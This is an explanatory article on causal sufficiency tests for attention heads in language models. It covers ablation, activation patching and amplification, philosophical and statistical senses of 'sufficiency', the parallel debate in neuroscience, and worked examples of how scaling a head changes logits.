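# Causal sufficiency tests for attention heads

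## Attention heads and the ways to intervene on them

Researchers use a causal sufficiency test when they suspect that a particular attention head in a language model produces some behaviour. They strengthen the head's output and measure whether the behaviour appears or grows. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal parts of trained models to try to work out how they arrive at their outputs. Much of the field's work concerns attention heads, because a model has a fixed number of them and each does a fairly contained job, copying and transforming information from earlier words in a text to the current one.

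Causal sufficiency tests address an ordinary problem of causal inference. Suppose a researcher finds a head that is active whenever a model shows some behaviour. The head may be producing the behaviour, or it may be contributing nothing and only responding to the same feature of the text as the component that does produce it. The head would be just as reliably active in either case, so the researcher has to change it and see what happens to the behaviour. The result depends a good deal on which change the researcher makes.

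### How a head works

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" shows what heads are for. The natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences of this kind to analyze GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task has remained a standard test case. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) used the same sentence to study how models change during training.

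The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token position starts with a vector for its token, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

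A layer consists of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which works on one position at a time, and attention heads, which are the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The model has to predict the next word from the vector at the last position, "to". That vector initially contains no information about Mary, so some head has to move the name there.

To do so, the head computes three vectors from the residual stream x at each position: a query, a key and a value. Each comes from multiplying x by a learned matrix (W_Q, W_K or W_V). The head compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. Later positions are off limits. The dot product of query and key gives a match score, which the head divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores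 into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1:

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Next the head takes the average of the values, using these weights, and multiplies it by its output matrix W_O. The result is the head output, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i:

h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · (W_V · x_j)

Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. An experimenter can intervene on either of these two separate operations.

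Textbooks usually present the last step differently, with the model stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding each head's output independently. Because a head's output is one term in a sum, an experimenter can delete, swap or enlarge it without changing the other terms in the layer. The change does reach later layers, which may respond to it.

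In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced the final step of the Mary task largely to three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), which they called "name mover heads". From the last position, these heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended to that token alone. The same name was among the five top-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier heads detect that John occurs twice and pass on a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to that name.

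### Measuring the answer

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities. For the Mary prompt, researchers usually report the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of D makes Mary e^D times as probable as John. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, a ratio of about 35 to 1, and the name in Mary's role had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. That percentage compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task.

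Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over probabilities because the residual stream is a sum. A component can therefore easily add a certain amount to the logit difference, whatever the rest of the model is doing. Its effect on a probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of both names equally, such as those that only signal that a name comes next.

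A known weakness of the logit difference is that it rises when Mary's logit rises but also when John's falls, and an intervention that simply damages the model can lower the logit of whichever answer was ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits too. Dahiya and Blondin guard against the problem with a second measure, which requires the correct name to gain on both the repeated name and a third name that is not in the prompt.

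### Ablation, patching and amplification

Researchers use ablation to test whether a head is necessary for a behaviour. They remove the head's contribution and check whether the behaviour weakens or disappears. The simplest version, zero ablation, replaces the head's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant, which zeroing also removes. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the same sentence templates but contained three unrelated names, so the average could still carry the fact that the head was outputting a name, but not which name.

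In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves a head's output, and then runs the model on a target prompt with the saved output pasted in place of the head's own. Suppose the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. If pasting in one head's output moves the model's answer on the target prompt toward John, that output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the choice of source determines what the experiment can find. For the target "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian source locates where the model represents the language, and patching from a source about the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark. Patching from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests which activations restore the behaviour, and patching in the other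 direction tests which ones break it.

A common first step is to patch each head in turn. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a typical result, in which most heads had little or no effect on the model's answer and a handful in the middle layers had a large one. Patching the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the effect. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing, which is evidence that the recovery depended on which heads were patched and not only on how many.

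Amplification multiplies a head's output by a factor α greater than 1, so that the residual stream receives α · h_i instead of h_i. A multiplier of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 amounts to zero ablation, and a negative value reverses the signal. This tests whether more of what the head already does produces more of the behaviour, without needing a second prompt. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes a 2025 experiment by Basile and colleagues on heads linked to colour in a model that describes images. Setting α = 5 filled the descriptions with colour words, and setting α = −1 removed colours from them.

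Some researchers multiply a single attention weight A_ij instead of the head's whole output, so that the head draws more heavily on one chosen token. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) does this in Llama 3.1 8B, with multipliers of 5 and then 50. This need not give the same result as scaling the whole output, which enlarges everything the head has gathered from every position.

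### From attention maps to head removal

Attention weights are easy to plot as a map of which words a model attends to, and for some years before researchers turned to interventions, many papers treated these maps as explanations of the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption. In one example, a model correctly classified a film review as negative with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a very different set of attention weights, concentrated on the word "was", and the model's output stayed the same. If both sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can show which word was responsible for it.

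Jain and Wallace's result is limited because they worked mainly with BiLSTMs, an older recurrent design, and found that attention worked better as an explanation in simpler feed-forward models. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed their general conclusion and proposed a diagnostic for judging when attention weights are meaningful. Kadem and Zheng (2026) take a middle position that seems right: attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses about a head, but testing those hypotheses requires an intervention.

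Removing heads became the popular intervention. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave every head a variable equal to 1 or 0 and used it to turn heads off one at a time. In the encoder of a translation model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations scored higher. When they removed many heads together, they could prune about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in Google's BERT, before the damage became noticeable. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained a gate on each head to close wherever possible. They pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the usual 100-point measure of translation quality. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending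 to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, were pruned last.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) carried out more than 50,000 head ablations in 34 language models to study induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but they had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

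Later work on larger models broadly supports the earlier findings but complicates them. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted a gate between 0 and 1 to every head in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the gates twice, first with a slight push toward open and then with a slight push toward closed. A head whose gate stays open under both pushes helps with the task, one whose gate stays shut under both interferes with it, and one whose gate follows the push is irrelevant. On tests of syntax and common sense, a little under two thirds of the heads were irrelevant. On mathematics, only 39% were irrelevant and more than half helped. These roles were not very stable across repeated fits. 84% of heads were classified as helping or interfering in at least one of ten fits, but far fewer were in all ten.

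### What removal leaves open

All of these methods weaken heads and compare the weakened model with the original. Even Nam and colleagues' gates stop at 1, the head's normal strength. Kadem and Zheng note that ablation mainly tests necessity and leaves sufficiency open. These comparisons don't show whether strengthening a head would increase the behaviour.

Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the name movers' attention to John. Removing their signal clearly increases attention to the wrong name, but strengthening it might do very little. Attention weights add up to 1, so if almost all of the weight is already on Mary, there is hardly any left to shift. A head can therefore be necessary for a behaviour even if strengthening its signal doesn't produce more of that behaviour.

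Removal can also understate a head's importance. Name mover heads write the answer to the task, yet when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over.

Early in training, the Pythia models (a family of open models with saved checkpoints) go through a phase in which they score John above Mary more often than not. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that will later lower John's score gives less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name during this phase, and its output barely lowers that name's logit. Removing the head at this stage would change almost nothing, and would not show whether the head could correct the mistake if it did more. Dahiya and Blondin instead copied the head's parameters from the end of training into the early model. Across three model sizes, this recovered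 35 to 68% of the total improvement in logit difference that the models reach by the end of training. The transplant changes where the head attends and what it outputs, whereas amplification would change only the size of the early head's output.

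## What it means for a head to be sufficient

Researchers who amplify a head and see more of a behaviour usually report that the head is "sufficient" for it. The word comes from logic, where it has a strict meaning that no attention head could satisfy. Philosophers, statisticians and biologists have loosened that meaning in different ways, and interpretability researchers borrow from all of them. The same experiment can therefore support a sufficiency claim in one sense and contradict it in another.

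### Logical sufficiency and background conditions

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q is true whenever P is. Grace Lindsay's essay in The Transmitter about the same vocabulary in brain research, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, uses bachelors as an example. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, because a bachelor also has to be an adult man.

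A head would be logically sufficient for a behaviour if its output guaranteed that behaviour, whatever the prompt and whatever the rest of the model did. No head meets this standard. A name mover head in GPT-2 small writes a vector that favours "Mary", but that vector affects the prediction only because the unembedding matrix converts it into logits, and only if later layers don't cancel it. With a different unembedding matrix, the same vector would favour some other word.

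The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a weaker condition in 1965, in an account of causation. His example was a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. A short circuit can't burn down a house without other conditions, such as flammable material nearby, and the fire could have started another way. But the conditions actually present would not have produced a fire without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* defines as an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

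A head's signal is an INUS condition of a behaviour if four things are true:

- The signal and some set of background conditions (the prompt, the weights, the other heads) together produce the behaviour.
- The same background without the signal does not.
- The signal without the background does not.
- Some other combination of conditions also produces the behaviour.

One successful amplification establishes all four. Suppose a model ranks "John" above "Mary" on some prompt when α = 1, and "Mary" above "John" when α = 5. The fivefold signal, this prompt and these weights together make "Mary" rank higher, while the same prompt and weights with the normal signal do not. The fivefold signal would have no effect without the rest of the model, and on many other prompts the model ranks "Mary" higher without amplification.

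Mackie's INUS condition is easy to meet. A researcher who changes almost any component by a large enough amount will find some prompt on which the answer flips. *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a University of Idaho course handout, describes a cause as "at least" an INUS condition in the relevant context, so the condition is a minimum. Here the fivefold signal meets it, which does not show whether the head contributes to the behaviour at its ordinary strength.

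### The probability of sufficiency

Mackie's account belongs to a tradition that defines causes by regularity: a cause is something that its effect regularly follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), such theories lost ground after David Lewis criticised them in 1973 and analysed causation through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later attached probabilities to these statements. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a cause X and an outcome Y that can each be 1 (present) or 0 (absent), and define:

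PS = P(Y would be 1 if X were set to 1, given X = 0 and Y = 0)

PN = P(Y would be 0 if X were set to 0, given X = 1 and Y = 1)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding a cause would have produced an outcome, among cases where both were absent. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing the cause would have prevented the outcome, among cases where both were present. Wilson (2025), in *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, illustrates the difference with programmes that reduce wolf numbers to help caribou. For ranges that had a programme and saw caribou growth rates rise, PN is the probability that the rates would not have risen without it. For ranges that had no programme and saw no rise, PS is the probability that a programme would have raised them.

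In an amplification test, X = 0 can stand for the head at its normal strength and X = 1 for the head multiplied by some chosen α. Among the prompts on which the normal model doesn't show the behaviour, PS is then the share on which amplifying the head produces it.

In most sciences nobody can measure this share directly, because nobody can observe the same person, or the same caribou range, both with and without the cause at the same moment. Tian and Pearl show that even a perfectly randomised experiment usually gives only a range of possible values. To get a single number, the researcher also has to assume monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the outcome in any individual case. Under that assumption:

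PS = [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / [1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)]

Suppose a model shows some behaviour on 40 of 100 prompts. After amplification, 24 of the other 60 prompts begin to show it, but 10 of the original 40 stop. PS is 24/60, or 0.40. If a researcher knew only the totals, 40 before and 54 after, and assumed monotonicity, they would calculate PS as (0.54 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 0.23. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl's bounds would allow any value from 0.23 to 0.90.

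With a language model, a researcher can run each prompt twice, changing only the head's multiplier, and count the 24 prompts that flip. The 10 prompts that flip the other way are also worth reporting, because they show that amplifying the head damages the behaviour on some prompts.

PS still depends on α, the prompts, and the two conditions the researcher compares. It might be 0.1 at α = 2 and 0.4 at α = 5, and a different set of prompts could change both figures. If X = 0 meant that the head was removed and X = 1 that it was at normal strength, PS would be the share of the ablated model's failures that disappear when the researcher restores the head. An ordinary ablation experiment already provides that information.

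### The inducing sense

By "sufficient", experimenters usually mean something less precise than the probability of sufficiency (PS). In the inducing sense, a head is sufficient for a behaviour on a stated set of prompts if strengthening or supplying its signal makes the behaviour appear or increase while the rest of the model runs as usual. The effect must also be larger than that of a matched control, such as applying the same multiplier to a head that should be irrelevant.

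Geneticists have used the word this way for decades. *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) describes the convention that a gene is sufficient for a process if a mutation that increases the gene's function causes the process to occur in excess, or at a time or place where it normally doesn't. "In excess" matters because PS applies only to cases where the outcome was absent to begin with, whereas a head can be sufficient in the inducing sense by strengthening a behaviour the model already shows.

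An amplification test can directly support a claim that a head is sufficient in the inducing sense, but it can never establish logical sufficiency. If the researcher also counts the prompts on which the model's answer flips, the test gives a value for the probability of sufficiency (PS) for that multiplier and those prompts.

A sufficiency test cannot show that the model normally produces the behaviour through that head. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this point about refusal, where a model declines harmful requests. If replacing some activations makes a model refuse, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention would work against new ways of tricking the model.

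### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain activation patching with two small circuits that make the differences easier to see. In each circuit, two heads, A and B, feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output directly. C switches on if either A or B is on in the OR circuit, but only if both are on in the AND circuit.

In the OR circuit, if all the components start off, switching on either A or B alone is enough to switch on C. If both heads are on, removing either one doesn't affect C, because the other keeps it on. Each head is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the AND circuit, switching on one head alone leaves C off, and removing either head when both are on switches C off, so each head is necessary but not sufficient.

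Pearl's probabilities add some detail. Suppose B is on for a fraction b of prompts, independently of A. Head A then has these values:

| Circuit | Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Probability of necessity (PN) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | 1 | 1 − b |
| C = A AND B | b | 1 |

In the AND circuit, switching on A works exactly when B is already on. If B is on for 95% of prompts, A has a PS of 0.95 and will look sufficient in nearly every experiment, although it can do nothing by itself. B has become part of the background, like the flammable material in Mackie's house. In the OR circuit, redundancy makes A look unnecessary. If B is on for 95% of prompts, removing A will almost never matter.

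Each direction of patching answers one of these two questions. Patching from a clean prompt (one that shows the behaviour) into a corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. If A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one, denoising finds both heads of the OR circuit but neither head of the AND circuit. Noising does the opposite, so a researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one kind of head.

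Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that denoising favours late components. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, pasting in the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", but pasting in the head's does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The neuron is sufficient in this test only because its clean output already contains the results of the earlier steps.

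Unlike denoising, amplification can't switch on a head that is completely off, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. It can only raise a weak signal. Suppose a head counts as on when its signal reaches 1, and A's signal is 0.3. Multiplying it by 4 raises it to 1.2. This switches on C in the OR circuit, but in the AND circuit C switches on only if B is already on. So if amplifying A fails to switch on C in an AND circuit, that doesn't show that A is uninvolved.

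Real heads rarely fit the AND or OR pattern exactly. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add an ADDER circuit, in which C receives the sum of A and B and each contributes a share of the effect. In this case, a larger multiplier produces steadily more of the behaviour. They also found that OR circuits in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND circuits often join paths with different functions that are all necessary. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a familiar but imperfect example of OR because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, backups tend to replace only part of the lost effect.

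### Four uses of the word in published work

Interpretability papers use "sufficient" for several operations. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns such as ABA and ABB made from arbitrary words. They patched head outputs between prompts with different patterns and measured how far the logits moved toward the answer their hypothesis predicted. They call the heads causally sufficient in the sense that perturbing the heads' outputs changes the model's responses predictably. As worded, this definition sets no minimum size for the change, so the model's top answer need not change.

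Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, set a clearer scale. They used pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". Let G be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". They replace a component's activations in the first sentence with those from the second and calculate:

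sufficiency = (G for the first sentence − G after the swap) / (G for the first sentence − G for the second)

A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the subject of the sentence.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that contains a website's domain name and IP address and asks for one of them. A control prompt contains the same record but asks for the website's category. The researchers inject a head's output from the first prompt into the control and measure how much the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rises. They then rank heads by the sum of this score and a necessity score, so a head can rank highly on necessity alone, as either head in an AND circuit would.

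The fourth usage is an isolation test. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the heads that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They call a group of heads sufficient if the model performs as well as before when they replace the outputs of all the other heads with averages.

| Paper | What the researchers do | What counts as sufficiency | Other heads |
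|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Patch head outputs between prompts with different patterns | Responses change predictably | Left running |
| Yao and colleagues | Swap activations between paired sentences | The predicted verb shifts toward the other sentence's verb | Left running |
| Kadir and colleagues | Inject a head's output into a control prompt | The retrieval answer becomes more probable | Left running |
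| Kim and colleagues | Keep only the chosen heads | Performance stays the same | Ablated |

The last column can change whether a head counts as sufficient. In the AND circuit, suppose that A carries the name "Mary" and B only signals that a name comes next. B is on in both the clean and the corrupted prompt. Patching A's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, so A is sufficient by Yao and colleagues' standard. Keeping only A removes B, and the answer disappears, so A is insufficient by Kim and colleagues' standard. Both results are correct. Yao and colleagues explain that they avoided an isolation test because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit, especially when the circuit is a single component.

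Some authors combine the two standards without noticing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. It then recommends testing this by patching the component into a corrupted run, where every other component is active too. A component could easily pass that test without meeting the definition.

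Similar looseness is common in interpretability research. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims. The papers tended to offer a good score on a validation measure as support for those claims. A second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For a sufficiency claim, the most useful item to list would be which parts of the model the researcher left running.

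### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar argument some years earlier. They can stimulate chosen neurons, for instance with light, and see whether an animal begins to fight, feed or freeze. Many follow geneticists in calling neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour if silencing the neurons stops the behaviour and stimulating them starts it.

In 2018 Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara urged biologists to abandon the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, as Anderson and Sternberg summarise their argument, the phrase expresses an equivalence. For example, a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. This equivalence does not hold for genes or neurons, since a gene can be sufficient for a process without being necessary if another gene does the same job. The Yoshiharas also objected that "sufficient" suggests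 that nothing else is required. They proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" as replacements.

Anderson and Sternberg replied that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a function and one that adds it, and not as a definition. No biologist who calls a gene sufficient, they argued, means that nothing else is required and that DNA alone in a test tube would produce the effect. They thought replacing "sufficient" with "inducing" merely exchanged one shorthand for another.

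Anderson and Sternberg accepted that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" becomes ambiguous when researchers manipulate a whole population of neurons. The neurons that start a behaviour when stimulated may not be the ones that stop it when silenced. Even a pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies presents this problem. One could argue that activating one of them is enough to start feeding, while preventing it requires silencing both, as in an OR circuit. Anderson and Sternberg suggest describing such neurons as necessary and sufficient "as a population".

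A useful distinction for amplification is between permissive and instructive factors. A car needs petrol to move, but a full tank doesn't make it go faster than half a tank, so petrol is permissive. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so telling them apart requires an experiment that increases one of them.

Other critics think neither vocabulary addresses the larger problem. Lindsay argues that a complex behaviour requires many conditions that are jointly sufficient, though none is sufficient alone. Neuroscientists almost never know all of them. When stimulating one brain area produces a behaviour, they usually can't see what state the downstream areas were in, and a slightly different experimental setup might have produced a different result. Lindsay therefore regards sufficiency as always conditional, and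 thinks researchers should spend their time identifying the conditions.

*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an example of such conditions. In the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory, stimulating most of the cells impairs memory formation and recall. Stimulating only the 4 to 6% of cells that were active when an animal formed a memory makes the animal behave as if it were recalling that memory. Whether the region is sufficient for recall therefore depends on how many cells the researcher stimulates and whether those cells were active when the memory formed.

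In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin goes further and doubts that these experiments explain behaviour at all. Triggering a behaviour in an experiment reproduces it in a particular context, but does not show that the same conditions cause it in nature.

### What carries over to language models

Several of these objections depend on the limits of working with brains. If a model's weights are available, a researcher can observe the downstream states that are hidden in Lindsay's objection by recording every activation between the amplified head and the output. If amplification works on one prompt and fails on another, the researcher can look for the component that responded differently. Researchers can also change exactly one head, whereas Anderson and Sternberg note that control over single neurons is rare outside worms and fly larvae. An animal's brain can reorganise during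 the days or weeks it may take to recover from a lesion. A model's weights stay the same throughout the test, although later layers can still respond to the change within a single run.

The problem with populations does apply to attention heads. If a researcher amplifies ten heads together and the behaviour appears, and then removes all ten and it disappears, three of the heads may be responsible for the first result and the other seven for the second. Testing heads one at a time is easy in a model, but it misses heads that work only in combination. The same problem can arise within a single head. Kadir and colleagues write a head's output as a sum over its dimensions, and the dimensions that matter when a researcher amplifies the head need not be the ones that matter when the researcher removes it.

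A car needs petrol to run, but adding more doesn't make it go faster, as pressing the accelerator does. Nearly the same distinction applies to attention heads. The heads in GPT-2 small that keep attention away from the repeated name may be more like petrol, because there is little attention left for a stronger signal to shift. The dentate gyrus findings are also a reason to be careful about dose. Amplifying a whole layer fivefold is a different experiment from amplifying one head fivefold, so a failure with the layer wouldn't refute a result from the single head.

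Gomez-Marin's objection also still applies, because perfect access to a model doesn't make an artificial intervention natural. Multiplying a head's output by 5 may produce a behaviour that the model ordinarily produces through a different mechanism. That access does let researchers check whether the head sends a similar signal when the behaviour occurs without intervention, but this is additional evidence that the amplification itself doesn't provide. Rerunning a prompt exactly doesn't show whether the result generalises either. As Joshi and colleagues point out, predicting an intervention's effect on other inputs from its effect on one requires a further model of how the system works.

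The Yoshiharas seem to have the better case on wording for language models. Anderson and Sternberg could rely on geneticists to understand "sufficient" as referring to an experiment that adds a function to an otherwise intact organism. Interpretability researchers have no such shared understanding, since some use the word for experiments that remove nearly everything else. "Inducing" avoids that confusion. Authors who prefer "sufficient" can also avoid it by stating the multiplier, the prompts, the controls and which parts of the model they left running.

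## How amplifying a head changes a model's output

A multiplier of 5 can have very different effects depending on what the researcher multiplies. The head output at position i is W_O · Σ_j A_ij · v_j, where v_j is the value vector at position j. A researcher can multiply the whole sum, the value vectors, or the attention weights A_ij, either before or after the softmax. Some of these interventions are mathematically the same, but others can push the model's answer in opposite directions on the same prompt.

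### Five interventions and when they coincide

| Intervention | What changes | Attention to the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the head output | h_i becomes α · h_i | Stays the same |
| Scale the value vector of token j | v_j becomes α · v_j | Stays the same |
| Scale one attention weight after the softmax | A_ij becomes α · A_ij | Stays the same |
| Add a bias B to one match score before the softmax | A_ij becomes e^B · A_ij / (1 + (e^B − 1) · A_ij) | Shrinks if B is positive |
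| Force attention to a level C | A_ij becomes C | Becomes 1 − C in total |

The simplest way to amplify a head is to scale its output. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, point out that this is equivalent to multiplying the head's weights in the output matrix by the same factor. It is also equivalent to scaling all the head's value vectors by that factor, because averaging the values and applying the output matrix are both linear. These equivalences hold only if the researcher scales the output at every position.

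Scaling the value vector of token j and scaling the attention weight A_ij both change the head output at position i to:

h_i + (α − 1) · A_ij · W_O · v_j

However, scaling token j's value vector changes the head's output at every later position that attends to j, because all of those positions use the same vector. In many recent models, it also changes the output of other heads, because each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer and only 8 sets of keys and values, so scaling one value vector there alters the output of four heads. To test a single head in such a model, a researcher has to scale that head's output or attention weights instead.

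Adding a bias before the softmax works differently. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding B to one of them multiplies its exponential by e^B, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A bias of B is therefore the same as multiplying the weight by e^B after the softmax and renormalising. Forcing attention to C amounts to adding a bias that varies from prompt to prompt:

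B = log(C / (1 − C)) − log(A_ij / (1 − A_ij))

Suppose a head gives Mary an attention weight of 0.2. Multiplying this weight by 5 after the softmax raises it to 1.0 and the total to 1.8. Adding a bias of log 5, about 1.6, to Mary's score before the softmax instead raises her weight to 1.0/1.8, or 0.56, and cuts the combined weight on all other tokens from 0.8 to 0.44. Raising Mary's weight to 0.99 takes a bias of about 6. Because the softmax renormalises the weights, the head's output is still an average over tokens, which limits its strength. Multiplying after the softmax without renormalising removes this limit. A multiplier of 50, which researchers have used on heads that affect whether a model relies on memorised facts or the prompt, would turn a weight of 0.2 into 10.

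Different ways of amplifying a head can push the output in opposite directions. Suppose a head copies the names it attends to, adding 5 times its attention weight on a name to that name's logit. If its attention weights are 0.2 on Mary and 0.3 on John, it contributes 5 × (0.2 − 0.3), or −0.5, to the difference between Mary's logit and John's. Scaling the head's output by 4 changes this contribution to −2.0, which favours John even more. Scaling only Mary's attention weight by 4 changes it to +2.5, or about +1.6 if the weights are renormalised to sum to 1. Scaling Mary's weight, unlike scaling the output, tests whether the head would produce the answer "Mary" if it attended to her more.

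### A worked example

Suppose the rest of the model contributes −2.0 to the logit difference between Mary and John, and one head contributes +0.5. At normal strength the total is −1.5, so the model prefers John. With a multiplier of α on the head's output:

logit difference = −2.0 + 0.5α

The logit difference between Mary and John reaches zero at α = 4, so any larger multiplier makes Mary more probable than John. At α = 8 the difference is +2.0, which makes Mary about seven times as probable.

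This calculation leaves out the normalisation of the residual stream vector before the unembedding. Most models divide the vector by a measure of its size, and some also subtract its mean first. Doubling the length of the vector therefore leaves the logits practically the same. Amplifying a head makes the vector longer, so normalisation scales down everything in it, including the head's own contribution.

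Say the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 2, at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the stream's length is √(100 + 4α²). If −2.0 and +0.5 are the contributions to a stream of length 10, then:

logit difference = (−2.0 + 0.5α) · 10 / √(100 + 4α²)

| Multiplier α | Without normalisation | Length of the stream | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 10.2 | −1.5 |
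| 4 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 33.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 23.0 | 100.5 | 2.3 |

Normalisation doesn't move the point where the answer flips, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. But it does flatten the curve, so at α = 8 the difference is about 1.1 instead of 2.0, and Mary is about three times as probable as John instead of seven. As α increases, the head's output becomes nearly the whole stream, and the difference approaches 0.5 × 10/2 = 2.5. This limit depends on the direction of the head's output, not its size. A head whose output pointed in the same direction but was half as long would have the same limit, but would need twice the multiplier to get equally close to it.

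Amplifying a head has almost no effect if the head contributes very little to begin with. If it contributes +0.01 instead of +0.5, a multiplier of 8 raises this to 0.08, and flipping the answer would take a multiplier above 200. A head often contributes little because it isn't attending to anything informative. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink because attention to it carries no information about the text. Scaling such a head's output mainly multiplies what the head reads from that token.

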